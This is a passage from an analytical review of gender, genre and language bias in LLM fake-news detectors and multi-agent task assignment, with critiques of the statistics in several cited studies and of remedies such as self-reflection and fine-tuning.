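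The experiment is therefore some evidence that a system can tolerate a one-sided search. It doesn't show how the system treats the two sides of a political dispute, because the prompts asked for support or refutation of every claim, whatever its politics.

### Real entertainment news labelled fake

Entertainment reporters often get their facts right, but they write about private lives in a vivid style that a detector may associate with fake news. Lai tested whether models distrust real entertainment news more than real hard news, meaning reports on public affairs such as politics and crime. All the articles came from GossipCop, a collection of celebrity-related stories labelled real or fake, which reduced differences in how the two groups had been gathered and labelled. As a result, even the hard news was mostly about celebrities. One example was a toxicology report on the musician Prince.

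Four models received only the text of each article, with no search tool and no information about the publisher. They answered "real" or "fake" at temperature zero. The table shows how often they labelled real articles as fake.

| Model | Entertainment (1,421 articles) | Hard news (379 articles) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 10.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 8.8 points |
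| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2 points |

The gaps for DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 are far too large to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for both). The lower bounds of their 95 percent confidence intervals are about 7 and 5 points. The differences for Claude and Gemini are well within what chance would produce.

Lai concludes that mislabelling real entertainment news as fake is a weakness of particular models and not an inevitable result of asking a model to judge news without evidence. The low false positive rates of Claude and Gemini support this, but a model that labelled every article real would also have no false positives and no gap. DeepSeek is the only model for which Lai reports the share of fake articles caught, which was about half, so it isn't clear whether Claude and Gemini were better at telling real from fake or just labelled more articles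 real.

The way Lai sorted the articles could also have contributed to the gaps. Lai used DeepSeek, with instructions that described entertainment news as "exaggerated, emotionally vivid, hyperbolic". Two human coders checked 400 articles, and their agreed labels matched DeepSeek's for 93 percent. But if DeepSeek put the articles that sounded least believable in the entertainment group, it would later be more likely to call them fake. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 took no part in the sorting and had nearly the same gap.

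The two models often failed on the same articles. DeepSeek made 249 errors on real entertainment news and GPT-5.2 made 297, with 135 articles appearing in both lists. If their errors were independent, they would share only about 52 (249 × 297 / 1,421). Using one model to check the other would therefore often repeat the mistake.

### Changing the style

If the vivid style causes the models to misjudge the articles, rewriting them in a plainer style should reduce the errors. Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 real entertainment articles as hard news and then asked all four models to judge both versions.

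| Model | Labelled fake before | Labelled fake after | Errors corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 | 16 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rewriting did not reduce errors for any model. GPT-5.2 made more errors, with seven answers becoming wrong and two becoming right, but this is not strong evidence of harm because nine coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 18 percent of the time.

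These results make it unlikely that style explains the whole gap, but style may still contribute to it. The rewritten articles were 40 percent shorter on average, and an automatic check found that they kept only about half of the names of people, places and organisations. Details such as names make a report easier to believe. A calmer style may have made the articles more credible while the missing details made them less so. Separating these effects would require a control version that is equally short but keeps the original style.

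Lai also read the one-sentence explanations for 85 false positives from DeepSeek and GPT-5.2. In 29, the model treated claims about someone's private life as impossible to verify, even though spokespeople, interviews and court filings often confirm such stories. In 21, it treated entertainment journalism in general as unreliable. Another six explanations did both, and the remaining 29 did neither. Only one person sorted the explanations, they weren't a random sample, and a model's explanation may not reflect what caused its verdict.

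### A prompt that helped one model

Lai tried four prompts to reduce these errors. One reminded the model that celebrity news is often verifiable, another asked it to focus on the specific factual claims, and a third combined the two. The fourth told the model that it was a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism and should judge the article only by its claims. This expert prompt did best in a small pilot with DeepSeek, so Lai tested it on all 249 of DeepSeek's errors.

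In the same test, Lai also reran the original, neutral prompt, and 94 of the 249 articles (37.8 percent) changed from "fake" to "real". Without this rerun, Lai could have mistaken many such changes for an effect of the expert prompt. Any test that starts from a model's errors has this problem. An article with an even chance of either verdict enters the test only if the model gets it wrong the first time, and half the time the next run will get it right.

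For the same reason, the 37.8 percent does not measure how often DeepSeek changes its verdict on articles in general. If its overall error rate on the 1,421 real articles stayed the same, it must have misjudged about 94 articles on the rerun that it had first judged correctly. That would make 188 changed verdicts in total, or about 13 percent of all the articles.

The neutral prompt left 155 errors, and the expert prompt corrected 77 of them (49.7 percent). Even this probably overstates the expert prompt's effect, because some of the 155 would have changed in another run of the neutral prompt. About 59 would have changed if they were as unstable as the original 249, though articles that the model has called fake twice should be more stable. The expert prompt itself would then account for between 18 and 77 corrections. Lai's paired test found a significant improvement, so the expert prompt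 did help, but measuring how much would have required a third run of the neutral prompt.

The expert prompt reduced DeepSeek's false positives without visibly increasing the number of fake articles it accepted. On 347 fake entertainment articles, the model detected 51.3 percent with the neutral prompt and 53.9 percent with the expert prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. It still missed almost half of the fake articles with either prompt.

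The same prompt failed with GPT-5.2. In a pilot with 44 real articles, GPT-5.2 called 33 fake with the neutral prompt. The expert prompt corrected three of these errors but introduced seven new ones among the other 11 articles. Each of the three other prompts corrected at most two errors and caused more than it corrected. The pilot was small, but it gives no reason to expect that a prompt developed for one model will help another.

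### Topic

Accuracy also varies with the subject. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Explore the Potential of LLMs in Misinformation Detection* that older models judged environmental and political news more accurately than entertainment and social news. Those models are now obsolete, and differences between topics need to be measured again for each new model.

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison, covering 61,514 claims from 2007 to 2024 in 30 languages, each with a verdict from a fact-checking organisation. Five models labelled the claims "true", "false" or "no verdict" from memory. The researchers counted partly false and misleading claims as false when scoring.

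GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had an error rate of 37.1 percent on claims about the economy and the environment and 21.9 percent on claims about health and pandemics. Saju and colleagues do not report error rates by topic for the other models, and they do not report refusals by topic.

These rates combine two kinds of error, labelling true claims false and labelling false claims true, so they also depend on how many claims on each topic are false. The share of true claims on each topic that the model labels false is a more useful measure of the risk to honest speakers. Lai measured this share for genres.

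Every model was less accurate on claims that sounded factual than on claims that sounded like opinions. The gap ranged from 10 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 19 points for GPT-3.5. Saju and colleagues suggest that the models rely on clues such as tone and plausibility, which help less with a sober statement about a number or an event. If so, a detector would be least reliable on statements like the tram claim, where checking the facts matters most.

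But GPT-3.5 itself sorted the claims into facts and opinions, and some of its sorting is questionable. For example, it classified as an opinion a German claim that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and so came from a laboratory. A model can reject such a claim without much knowledge. If many of the "opinions" were conspiracy theories like this, they would have been easier to judge mainly because they were implausible, not because they were opinions.

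Another result suggests that accuracy depends on more than knowledge. GPT-3.5 correctly judged about 66 percent of the claims made before its training data ended and about 80 percent of those made afterwards, even though that data couldn't have covered later events. Saju and colleagues mention wording clues and later fine-tuning as possible reasons. The more recent claims may also have included more obvious falsehoods.

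### Language and refusals

The differences between languages were even larger. GPT-3.5 made errors on 49.9 percent of Serbian claims, 46 percent of Arabic ones and 41.9 percent of Polish ones, but on only 17.1 percent of German and 12.5 percent of Dutch ones. Its verdicts on Serbian claims were about as accurate as a coin toss.

Some of this variation probably arises because fact-checkers in different countries check different kinds of claims. One organisation may concentrate on viral hoaxes, which are nearly all false, and another on statements by politicians, which are often true. Saju and colleagues partly addressed this with a regression that included the fact-checkers' labels, the type of claim and its age. Even then, the odds of a correct verdict were only 0.43 times as high for Arabic as for English, 0.50 times for Italian and 0.58 times for Polish, so language, or something closely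 connected with it, seems to matter.

The amount of available training text can't be the only reason, since Italian and Polish are well represented online. A lack of information about local politics may be another. A model may process Polish well and still lack facts about a Polish budget dispute. Translating the same claims into several languages would separate the two explanations, because a model that lacked the facts would still fail on the Polish dispute in English, while one that had trouble only with the language would succeed.

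The models also differed in how often they refused to give a verdict. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73.3 percent, but that figure excludes the claims it refused to judge. The next table shows each outcome as a share of all claims, calculated from the published accuracy and refusal rates.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 15.2% | 43.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.9% | 25.5% | 16.6% |
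| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2% | 32.4% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.6% | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 33.8% | 29.5% | 36.7% |

GPT-4o gave the fewest wrong verdicts, but it gave fewer correct ones than GPT-3.5 or the small Llama model. The better choice depends on whether a wrong verdict does more harm than no verdict. A platform that removes posts automatically should probably prefer GPT-4o, while a newsroom that uses a model to suggest claims for human checking might accept more errors.

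Refusals can also be unfair. If a detector declines more claims in one language, people who read that language get fewer fact-checks, even if the verdicts they do get are just as accurate. Saju and colleagues found that refusal rates varied by language and model, and rose for recent claims. On a further set of claims from August 2024 to February 2025, GPT-4o declined 51.6 percent and GPT-3.5 declined 34.7 percent, about twice its earlier rate. Declining is sensible when events are missing from a model's training data, but it means a detector without search helps least with new rumours.

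## How agents assign tasks by gender

When several agents check a claim together, the way they divide the work can follow a stereotype too. Borah and Mihalcea studied how groups of agents assign tasks at work, at school and at home. Their experiment does not concern misinformation, but it matters for detectors because fact-checking agents might divide their work in the same way, and because it is a main source of evidence for self-reflection and fine-tuning as remedies for bias.

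### The experiment

GPT-4 wrote 111 short scenarios set in families, offices, hospitals, politics, the law, schools and teams in general. Each has three or four people and as many tasks as people. In one, Rachel, Alex, James and Lily have to keep a school's computer lab running. Two of the tasks are stereotypically male (repairing computers and providing technical support) and two are stereotypically female (managing the sign-in sheet and organising the schedule). Every scenario has as many stereotypically male tasks as men, so the tasks can always be divided strictly by gender.

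Each agent plays one of the people. It knows everyone's name and gender but nothing about their skills, so it has no good reason to prefer one division of the work over another. The agents run as separate copies of the same model, each with its own memory, and go through four rounds:

1. In the first assignment, each agent allocates all the tasks without seeing the other agents' lists.
2. In the first discussion round, each agent defends its own list in at most two sentences.
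3. In the second discussion round, the prompt asks the agents to be open to other views and reach a consensus.
4. In the final assignment, each agent writes a new list with the whole conversation in memory. The final lists don't have to agree.

Borah and Mihalcea ran two versions of the experiment. In the "no goal" version, the agents were free to choose. In the "goal" version, the researchers privately instructed every agent to claim the same task for itself. For comparison, they gave each scenario to a single model without personas or discussion. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and the small open model Mistral 7B, and averaged the results over five runs.

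### The score and its chance level

With two men, two women and two tasks of each kind, there are three possible outcomes. An assignment is *stereotypical* if the men get both male tasks and the women get both female tasks. It is *anti-stereotypical* if this is reversed, and *neutral* if one man and one woman share each kind of task. The bias score is

score = share of stereotypical assignments − share of anti-stereotypical assignments

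The score runs from −1 to 1. A score of 0 can mean that every assignment is neutral or that the two kinds of bias cancel out, although the second case did not occur in the experiment.

If a model gave each person one task at random, the two male tasks would be equally likely to go to any of six pairs of people. One pair is both men (a stereotypical assignment), one is both women (anti-stereotypical), and four are a man and a woman (neutral). Random assignments would therefore be stereotypical 17 percent of the time and anti-stereotypical equally often, for an average score of 0. The single models produced stereotypical assignments 50 to 71 percent of the time and anti-stereotypical ones at most 1 percent.

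The chance level is higher in scenarios with three people. With two men and one woman, a random assignment gives the woman the only female task one time in three, which counts as stereotypical. Otherwise she and one of the men get the male tasks, which the scoring rule counts as neutral. An anti-stereotypical assignment is impossible because each person gets one task, so the woman can't take both male tasks. Random choice therefore gives an average score of 0.33. The dataset contains both group sizes, so its chance level is between 0 and 0.33. Because random choice can also give a positive average, the fact that every score was positive is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, but the single models' scores of 0.49 to 0.70 are well above the chance range.

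The order of the names doesn't seem to explain the result either. The published examples list the male tasks first. In the four examples with four people, a model that matched tasks to names in order would produce three neutral assignments and one anti-stereotypical one.

### What the models did

| Model | Setting | Stereotypical | Neutral | Anti-stereotypical | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Single model | 52% | 48% | 0% | 0.52 |
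| | No goal, first | 54% | 44% | 1% | 0.53 |
| | No goal, final | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0.57 |
| | Goal, first | 33% | 61% | 6% | 0.27 |
| | Goal, final | 59% | 40% | 1% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | Single model | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.70 |
| | No goal, first | 47% | 49% | 4% | 0.44 |
| | No goal, final | 58% | 38% | 4% | 0.55 |
| | Goal, first | 54% | 42% | 5% | 0.49 |
| | Goal, final | 63% | 36% | 1% | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | Single model | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.49 |
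| | No goal, first | 54% | 44% | 3% | 0.51 |
| | No goal, final | 55% | 43% | 3% | 0.52 |
| | Goal, first | 30% | 66% | 4% | 0.25 |
| | Goal, final | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0.57 |

For GPT-4's first lists in the goal version, the paper gives a neutral share of 58 percent, which is almost certainly an error for 42 percent, the figure used here. The published figure is exactly the sum of the other two shares and would make the row add up to 117 percent. The score doesn't depend on this figure.

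Borah and Mihalcea also examined a group of two female and two male students with a computer science project. The agents tended to describe the men as logical and technically strong, and the women as creative and organised. When choosing a leader, GPT-4's agents picked a man every time, and the other two models' agents did so 60 percent of the time. Half of the group was male and there were only five runs, so 60 percent is no evidence of a preference.

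When the agents had to blame someone for a missed deadline, they named a man 70 to 80 percent of the time. One reason they gave was that the men must have been doing the most important and time-consuming parts of the work. The stereotype that leads agents to give men the technical tasks can therefore also lead them to blame men when something goes wrong.

### Does discussion increase the bias?

Borah and Mihalcea conclude that interaction between agents increases bias. A review, *Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering* (2026), cites their study as evidence that interaction "amplif[ies] bias across rounds". The score rose from the first to the final lists in all six comparisons, but the comparisons do not all support the same conclusions.

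The largest rises in score, 0.30 for GPT-3.5 and 0.32 for Mistral, occurred in the goal version, where the instruction had made the first lists less stereotypical. If all four agents claim the job of repairing the computers, each woman's list gives a male task to a woman, so it can't be stereotypical. During the discussion, the agents had to settle who would get the job, and the scores ended up close to those in the no-goal version. The discussion therefore undid an artificial correction, which is a weaker finding than if it had created new bias.

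In the no-goal version, the score rose by 0.11 for GPT-4, 0.04 for GPT-3.5 and less than 0.01 for Mistral. Five runs of 111 scenarios with three or four agents each produce about 2,000 lists. Even if the lists were independent, random variation could easily change the score by more than Mistral's rise. Only GPT-4's rise is large enough to be convincing without a significance test.

Discussion within a team always raised the score, but whether the team's final assignments were more stereotyped than a single model's depended on the model. Teams of GPT-4 agents had final scores of 0.55 and 0.62, both below the 0.70 GPT-4 scored alone, so their assignments were less stereotyped. For the other two models, the team's final score was 0.03 to 0.08 higher than the single model's.

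GPT-4's agents may have started with lower scores because some of them claimed attractive tasks for themselves. In the student project, the agents often all voted for themselves as leader. When a female agent claims a technical task, its list becomes neutral or anti-stereotypical. Comparing the lists written by female and male agents would show whether this explains the lower scores.

Borah and Mihalcea suggest that groupthink, the tendency of close groups to suppress dissent, may explain the rise during discussion, but say that this needs further analysis. A simpler possibility is that stereotypical assignments are easier to agree on. Four people can share four tasks in 24 ways, of which 4 are stereotypical and 16 are neutral. Two agents who both want a neutral division will often disagree about who does what, while two who follow the stereotype at least agree on which pair should do the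 technical work. Agents seeking consensus could therefore settle on the stereotype more often without any of them becoming more prejudiced.

A control group in which each agent writes a second list without discussion would show how much of the rise in bias comes from the conversation. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) reports that in other agent systems, the growth of bias varies with the model and with whether the agents cooperate, debate or compete.

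### Scenarios written by GPT-4

GPT-4 wrote the scenarios when prompted for situations where implicit gender bias may occur. The scores therefore measure how models behave on material chosen to bring out stereotypes, and would probably be lower on ordinary task lists.

GPT-4 was also one of the models tested. If it strongly associates schedules with women, it will tend both to write scenarios in which scheduling is a female task and to give that task to women. This could partly explain its high score as a single model, and Borah and Mihalcea advise some scepticism about the GPT-4 results. Human annotators did recognise the stereotypes. Eight of them judged assignments based on the same scenarios and agreed with GPT-4's labels on whether bias was present 86 percent of the time. But this agreement doesn't make GPT-4's score comparable with those of the other models.

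For the same reason, the study is weak evidence for its claim that larger models are more biased. It compared only three models, and in the no-goal version GPT-4's final score was slightly below GPT-3.5's. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) used different tasks and found that larger models made more stereotyped word associations, but did not make more stereotyped decisions, such as who should lead a workshop.

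### Newer models

All three models date from 2023, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment with current ones. The closest newer study is *Once Upon a Team* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2026), which used real profiles from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek Chat each had to pick a team of six from a group of ten programmers and give every member one of 56 tasks. Each model made 1,000 decisions, ten for each of 100 groups. The models decided alone, so the study did not test the effect of discussion between agents.

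Parziale and colleagues report that the models gave women more communicative and supportive tasks and men more technical ones, but their regression results partly contradict this. The regression compared people with "she/her" and "he/him" pronouns, accounting for the experience and skills in their profiles. Relative to coding tasks, DeepSeek gave women fewer of the clerical and supportive tasks stereotypically associated with them. The ratio of clerical to coding tasks was 0.14 times as high for women as for men, and the ratio of supportive to coding tasks was 0.16 times as high.

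All three models also gave women fewer organisational tasks relative to coding. Whether this goes against the stereotype depends on what "organisational" means. In the scenarios written by GPT-4, organising a schedule is treated as a female task, but in this study the category covers project management, which is closer to leadership.

The choice of team members showed no consistent bias against women. With GPT-4o mini, women's odds of selection were 0.79 times those of men, but the other two models showed no significant difference. People with "they/them" pronouns had much lower odds, below 0.2 times those of men for every model. These results are less certain than they look because the regression treats ten repeated decisions about the same profile as decisions about ten different people.

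Real profiles may weaken the stereotype because they give the model other information to use. Parziale and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Treude and colleagues on the same 56 tasks, in which the model had no candidates to choose between. The model associated software testing with "he" in every case, and working out a project's requirements with "he" in only 6 percent of cases.

Current models also differ in how readily they act on a bias that someone else introduces. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, secretly told agents to favour one gender when predicting whether students would pass a mathematics course. When both agents in a team of two were told to favour female students, the gap in predicted failure rates shifted in those students' favour by 50 percentage points with Gemini 3 and by 13 with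 GPT-5.4. When both were told to favour male students, it shifted by 32 points with Gemini 3 and hardly at all with GPT-5.4. The bias came from the prompt, so this doesn't replicate the task-assignment study, but it suggests that results from one 2023 model are a poor guide to what another model will do now.

### What this could mean for fact-checking teams

A stereotyped division of labour could affect a team's verdicts only if the agents have names or personas that reveal a gender and decide for themselves who does what. Some roles would also need more influence over the verdict than others, and an agent's persona would have to change how well it does its job. If "Jack" and "Lily" run on the same model and work equally well, it makes no difference which of them compares the tram claim with the traffic counts.

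Many existing systems don't meet the first two conditions. In TRUST Agents and the Tribunal procedure, for example, the developers assigned the roles in advance and defined them by function. The risk is greater in systems that use a jury of personas or let agents organise themselves.

*Belief in Authority* (2026) points out that developers often give agents roles such as "Supervisor" or "CTO" without considering how a role's authority influences the other agents. If agents usually made a man the judge in a fact-checking team, the role could give his opinion extra weight.

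But agents can be less easily persuaded by men than by other genders. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2025) gave pairs of agents opposing answers to difficult science questions, then swapped the agents' genders while keeping the answers the same. In one comparison, the group was 8.4 percent more likely to adopt an answer when it came from the woman. In a separate test of persuasion with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an agent without a persona changed its mind for a man 40.8 percent of the time, at least 3.8 points less often than for any other gender. Agents could therefore give men the influential roles but listen to them less, and the combined effect on a verdict is hard to predict.

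The fourth condition has some support, although the evidence is mixed. In *Persuasion at Play*, Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas (2025) adapted the discussion protocol to misinformation. Pairs of agents with personas such as "female", "male", "rural" or "urban" judged whether rumours from Twitter and Reddit were true. For each rumour, they gave a verdict alone, read arguments for and against it, discussed it for two rounds and then gave a final verdict.

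Agents became more accurate when given arguments written by a language model and less accurate when given arguments written by people. Female agents gained more than male agents from the model's arguments and lost less from the human ones. However, female personas had been less accurate than male ones in a related test with one agent at a time, so the female agents may have had more room to improve.

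Costabile, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, found that agents' accuracy varied little with their assigned gender, age or politics. They gave the agents the demographic profiles of 200 people who had taken part in an earlier fact-checking study. Each agent chose a web page as evidence for a political or social statement, filled in a questionnaire and gave a verdict. The agents ran on three small models and worked separately.

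Neither experiment let agents assign roles to each other, and no published study seems to have tested whether biased role assignment in a fact-checking team changes its verdicts. Researchers could test this directly by letting named agents divide the work, recording their verdicts, and then repeating the task with the same agents' roles swapped. If the verdicts stayed the same, the biased assignment would make no practical difference to the people whose claims the team checks.

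Gender bias in assigning tasks could affect human fact-checkers' careers even if every verdict was correct. For example, a newsroom might ask a model to distribute claims among its staff, and the model might give men most of the claims about budgets and women most of those about celebrities.

### Which claims get checked

Gender can also influence fact-checking before anyone is assigned a claim. Fact-checkers receive far more claims than they can investigate, and they often prioritize those that could harm a particular group. In *Diverse, but Divisive*, Neumann, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could substitute for men's and women's opinions about this harm.

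Researchers collected 134 claims that fact-checkers had already investigated and added 26 obviously true or false statements as controls. Twenty-seven paid American workers used a scale from 1 to 6 to rate how likely each claim was to harm some demographic groups more than others. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rated the same claims, answering "as if you were" a man or a woman. It rated each claim separately and did not rank them, but a newsroom could use such ratings to decide which claims to check first.

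After putting all the ratings on a common scale, the researchers compared the gender gap in the model's answers with the gap among real people. For each claim, they calculated

*E* = (|*W*ₘ − *M*ₘ| − |*W*ₚ − *M*ₚ|) / √(1 + *σ*ₚ² + *σ*ₘ²)

where *W* and *M* are the average ratings from women and men, the subscripts m and p stand for the model and for people, and *σ*² is the variance of the ratings. The denominator gives less weight to claims on which ratings vary widely. A positive *E* means that the model exaggerates the difference between men and women.

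The model exaggerated the difference on eight of nine topics with one prompt and on seven with another. Sports was the only topic on which it did not exaggerate with either prompt. With the first prompt, the average *E* was 0.56 for abortion and 0.63 for claims about Black Americans, where surveys had led the researchers to expect some disagreement between men and women. The average was higher for health and science, at 0.72, where the researchers expected little disagreement.

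The first prompt mentioned the gender twice, once just before the rating, while the second mentioned it once. The second prompt reduced the exaggeration on most topics. *E* fell to 0.34 for health and science but stayed at about 0.55 for claims about American politicians, the military and foreign policy, which made up almost a third of the fact-checked claims.

If a newsroom relied on these ratings to find claims women consider especially harmful, it could spend its time on subjects about which men and women largely agree. Claims that matter more to women might then go unchecked.

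The model's ratings were also sometimes closer to one gender's when the prompt didn't mention gender. On abortion, they were much closer to men's ratings than to women's. The average squared difference was 0.86 for men and 2.16 for women with the first prompt, and 0.57 and 1.69 with the second. Fewer women than men rated each claim, so their averages were less precise, but this can explain only a small part of the gap. The squared difference also doesn't show whether the model rated these claims as more or less harmful than women did. On most other topics, the ratings were about equally close to men's and women's. Two other differences, where the ratings were closer to men's, were barely significant, and 20 tests would be likely to produce one such result by chance.

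The evidence comes from one old model and a small group of workers. Women provided only a third of the ratings, or about three per claim. Neumann and colleagues also treated ratings of different claims as independent, although the same few people supplied them, which makes the results look more certain than they are. However, averages from so few people differ partly by chance, so the real gap between men and women may be smaller than the measured one, and the model's exaggeration of it may be larger.

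A different prompt might match people's opinions better, but a newsroom would have to ask real men and women about the claims to find out which prompt does. Once it has their answers, it has less need for simulated ones.

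## Self-reflection, fine-tuning and the two combined

Borah and Mihalcea also tested self-reflection, fine-tuning and the two combined on the agents that had divided tasks by gender. Their experiment, like most research on reflection and bias, measured stereotypes rather than verdicts on claims, so it suggests what might work in a misinformation detector but can't confirm it.

### A reflection loop, step by step

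The loop had four steps:

1. **First answer.** Each agent assigns the tasks as before.
2. **Definition.** A new prompt describes implicit bias as following traditional stereotypes, such as linking men with technical work and women with creative work, without considering skills. One version of the prompt adds three examples of biased decisions and three of unbiased ones.
3. **Critique.** The agent says whether its own list was biased and gives reasons.
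4. **Revision.** The agent writes a new list before the usual discussion begins.

In one biased example, a banker and a professor both have important meetings on their daughter's birthday, and the answer assigns the childcare to the mother. In one unbiased example, a law firm promotes its top-performing female associate because of her record.

For the tram claim, the loop might start with a detector that labels the councilwoman's statement false because she "exaggerates her success". A second prompt defines a biased verdict as one that would have been different for a man given the same evidence. The model checks its explanation against this definition and flags the criticism of her tone. It then compares 16 percent with a fifth, and either accepts the claim as roughly right or rejects it because the figures differ.

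This version is harder than the original for two reasons. Borah and Mihalcea's prompt told the agents that one man and one woman should share each kind of task, but no prompt can specify the right verdict in advance, because it depends on the traffic counts. The agents could also find a stereotype by reading their own lists, whereas a detector checking a single verdict for bias would have to guess how it would have judged a councilman.

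### From instructions to self-criticism

The idea goes back to *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, in which Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic models with up to 175 billion parameters on BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotypes. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. Without further information, the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

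Adding a sentence that asked for an unbiased answer reduced the largest model's bias score by about 43 percent. Having the model first write about how to avoid stereotypes reduced it by about 84 percent. The effect appeared only in models with at least 22 billion parameters, but later work cited in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) found it in a safety-trained model with 3.8 billion.

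These models received the "self-correction" instruction before they answered, so they had no first answer to correct. In *Deceiving to Enlighten*, Cheng, Ma and Cao (2024) instead had models examine finished answers, and varied who the prompt named as the author. The models reported the fewest biases when the prompt presented the text as their own, more when it named another model, and most when it named a competitor. Reporting more biases doesn't necessarily make a model a more accurate critic, because it may simply judge a rival's text more harshly, and the count doesn't separate real biases from false alarms.

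Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, reduced the critique to the title question, which psychologists have long used to improve human decisions. He asked ChatGPT-4o to match words to "Sara" or "John", and it assigned home and family words to Sara and work words to John. When he asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list. More than ten runs gave similar results.

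Hills's demonstration doesn't measure how much the question reduces bias. Hills also didn't ask the question after answers that were already fair. If the model reports a possible bias every time, the report isn't evidence that the first answer was biased. A detector that behaved this way might abandon correct verdicts as readily as biased ones.

### What fine-tuning and reflection achieved

The full fine-tuning set contained two assignments for each of the 111 scenarios, one stereotyped and one balanced, with GPT-4's explanation of each. The half set contained only the balanced ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B to identify whether an assignment was biased and explain why, but not to assign tasks. They could not fine-tune GPT-4 at the time.

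The test of the remedies used 32 new scenarios from media and planning, two areas that the training set did not cover. In one scenario, a live news broadcast needs people to recalibrate the cameras, decorate the guest lounge and proofread the evening's scripts.

The combined treatment worked best for both models. With fine-tuning, reflection and worked examples, GPT-3.5's bias score fell to 0.01, where 0 means no overall stereotype. Mistral's lowest score was 0.16, or 0.06 when the researchers had privately told every agent to claim the same task. Fine-tuning reduced bias more overall than reflection alone, and its effect was already visible in the agents' first lists. Reflection helped Mistral more than GPT-3.5. Discussion after reflection reduced bias further, although discussion had increased it in untreated teams.

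The result of 0.01 is less precise than it looks. Each scenario contributes about 0.03 to the score, so if a single scenario had changed from neutral to stereotypical in every list, the score would have risen to about 0.04.

Borah and Mihalcea also tested how often the models could tell whether an assignment was biased:

| Model | Not fine-tuned | Half set | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% | 80% | 89% |
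| Mistral 7B | 59% | 33% | 69% |

The GPT-3.5 figures are consistent with a test of 46 cases, in which the rise from 74 to 89 percent is seven cases. After training on the half set, Mistral usually answered that no bias was present and was right only a third of the time. Yet when the agents assigned tasks, the half set reduced Mistral's bias more than the full set did, so Mistral can't have become fairer by getting better at recognising bias. It may have copied the balanced assignments in its training data. A misinformation detector has no similar pattern to copy, because correct verdicts needn't be balanced between men and women.

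The reflection prompt may also have worked mainly as an instruction to produce an equal split, which is the neutral point of the bias score. When Borah and Mihalcea tested single models without discussion, they gave this prompt before the first answer, and bias still fell for every model. The models had nothing to reflect on yet, so the instruction alone must have had an effect.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in earlier research. In a writing task with set constraints, self-correction had raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put clearer instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. A fair test of reflection should therefore compare it with a first prompt that contains the same instructions.

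### Overcorrection

Unlike those of the smaller models, GPT-4's bias scores fell below zero after reflection, which means it reversed the stereotype more often than it followed it. This is *overcorrection*, where a remedy replaces a bias with its opposite. Borah and Mihalcea say the result needs further analysis.

Two features of the experiment could have contributed to the negative scores. In the published examples, giving a woman childcare counts as biased and promoting a woman counts as unbiased, so a model could learn to give women the more prestigious role. The scoring could also produce negative scores in scenarios with only one man and one woman. Each person gets one task, so the assignment must either follow the stereotype or reverse it, and a model that consistently avoids the stereotype will score −1. Separate scores for each group size would show how much this affects the results.

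Ganguli and colleagues had already seen overcorrection in a test about admitting students to a law class. They changed only the student's race and measured how likely the model was to recommend admission. Without an instruction about fairness, the largest model favoured white students by 3 percentage points. When told to ignore race and reason about fairness first, it favoured Black students by 7 points.

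The size and direction of the effect also depended on how long the model had trained on human feedback. With the instruction to be fair but no written reasoning, the same model favoured white students by 15 points after 50 training steps, treated both groups about equally after 600, and favoured Black students by 10 points after 1,000. Telling a model to be fair can evidently make it overcorrect.

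Ganguli and colleagues point out that favouring a disadvantaged group can be justified in admissions, where it may correct a historical injustice. This argument doesn't apply to fact-checking, because accepting a false claim misinforms readers no matter who made it.

Overcorrection is a risk because some detectors, such as Gemma-3 and Llama-3.1 in the job-title experiment, already favour women. A reflection prompt that warned only about prejudice against women could increase that bias. Developers would need to measure the direction of a model's bias before choosing a prompt and again afterwards.

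### Accuracy and fairness in fake-news detection

Researchers have used reflection in fake-news detection, but mainly to improve accuracy. In *Is LLMs Hallucination Usable?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 a news item with its correct label and asked for an explanation. The model then rated the item's credibility from 0 to 100 in light of the explanation. If the rating hadn't moved far enough in the right direction, the model tried again. The researchers also had it write wrong explanations in a similar way.

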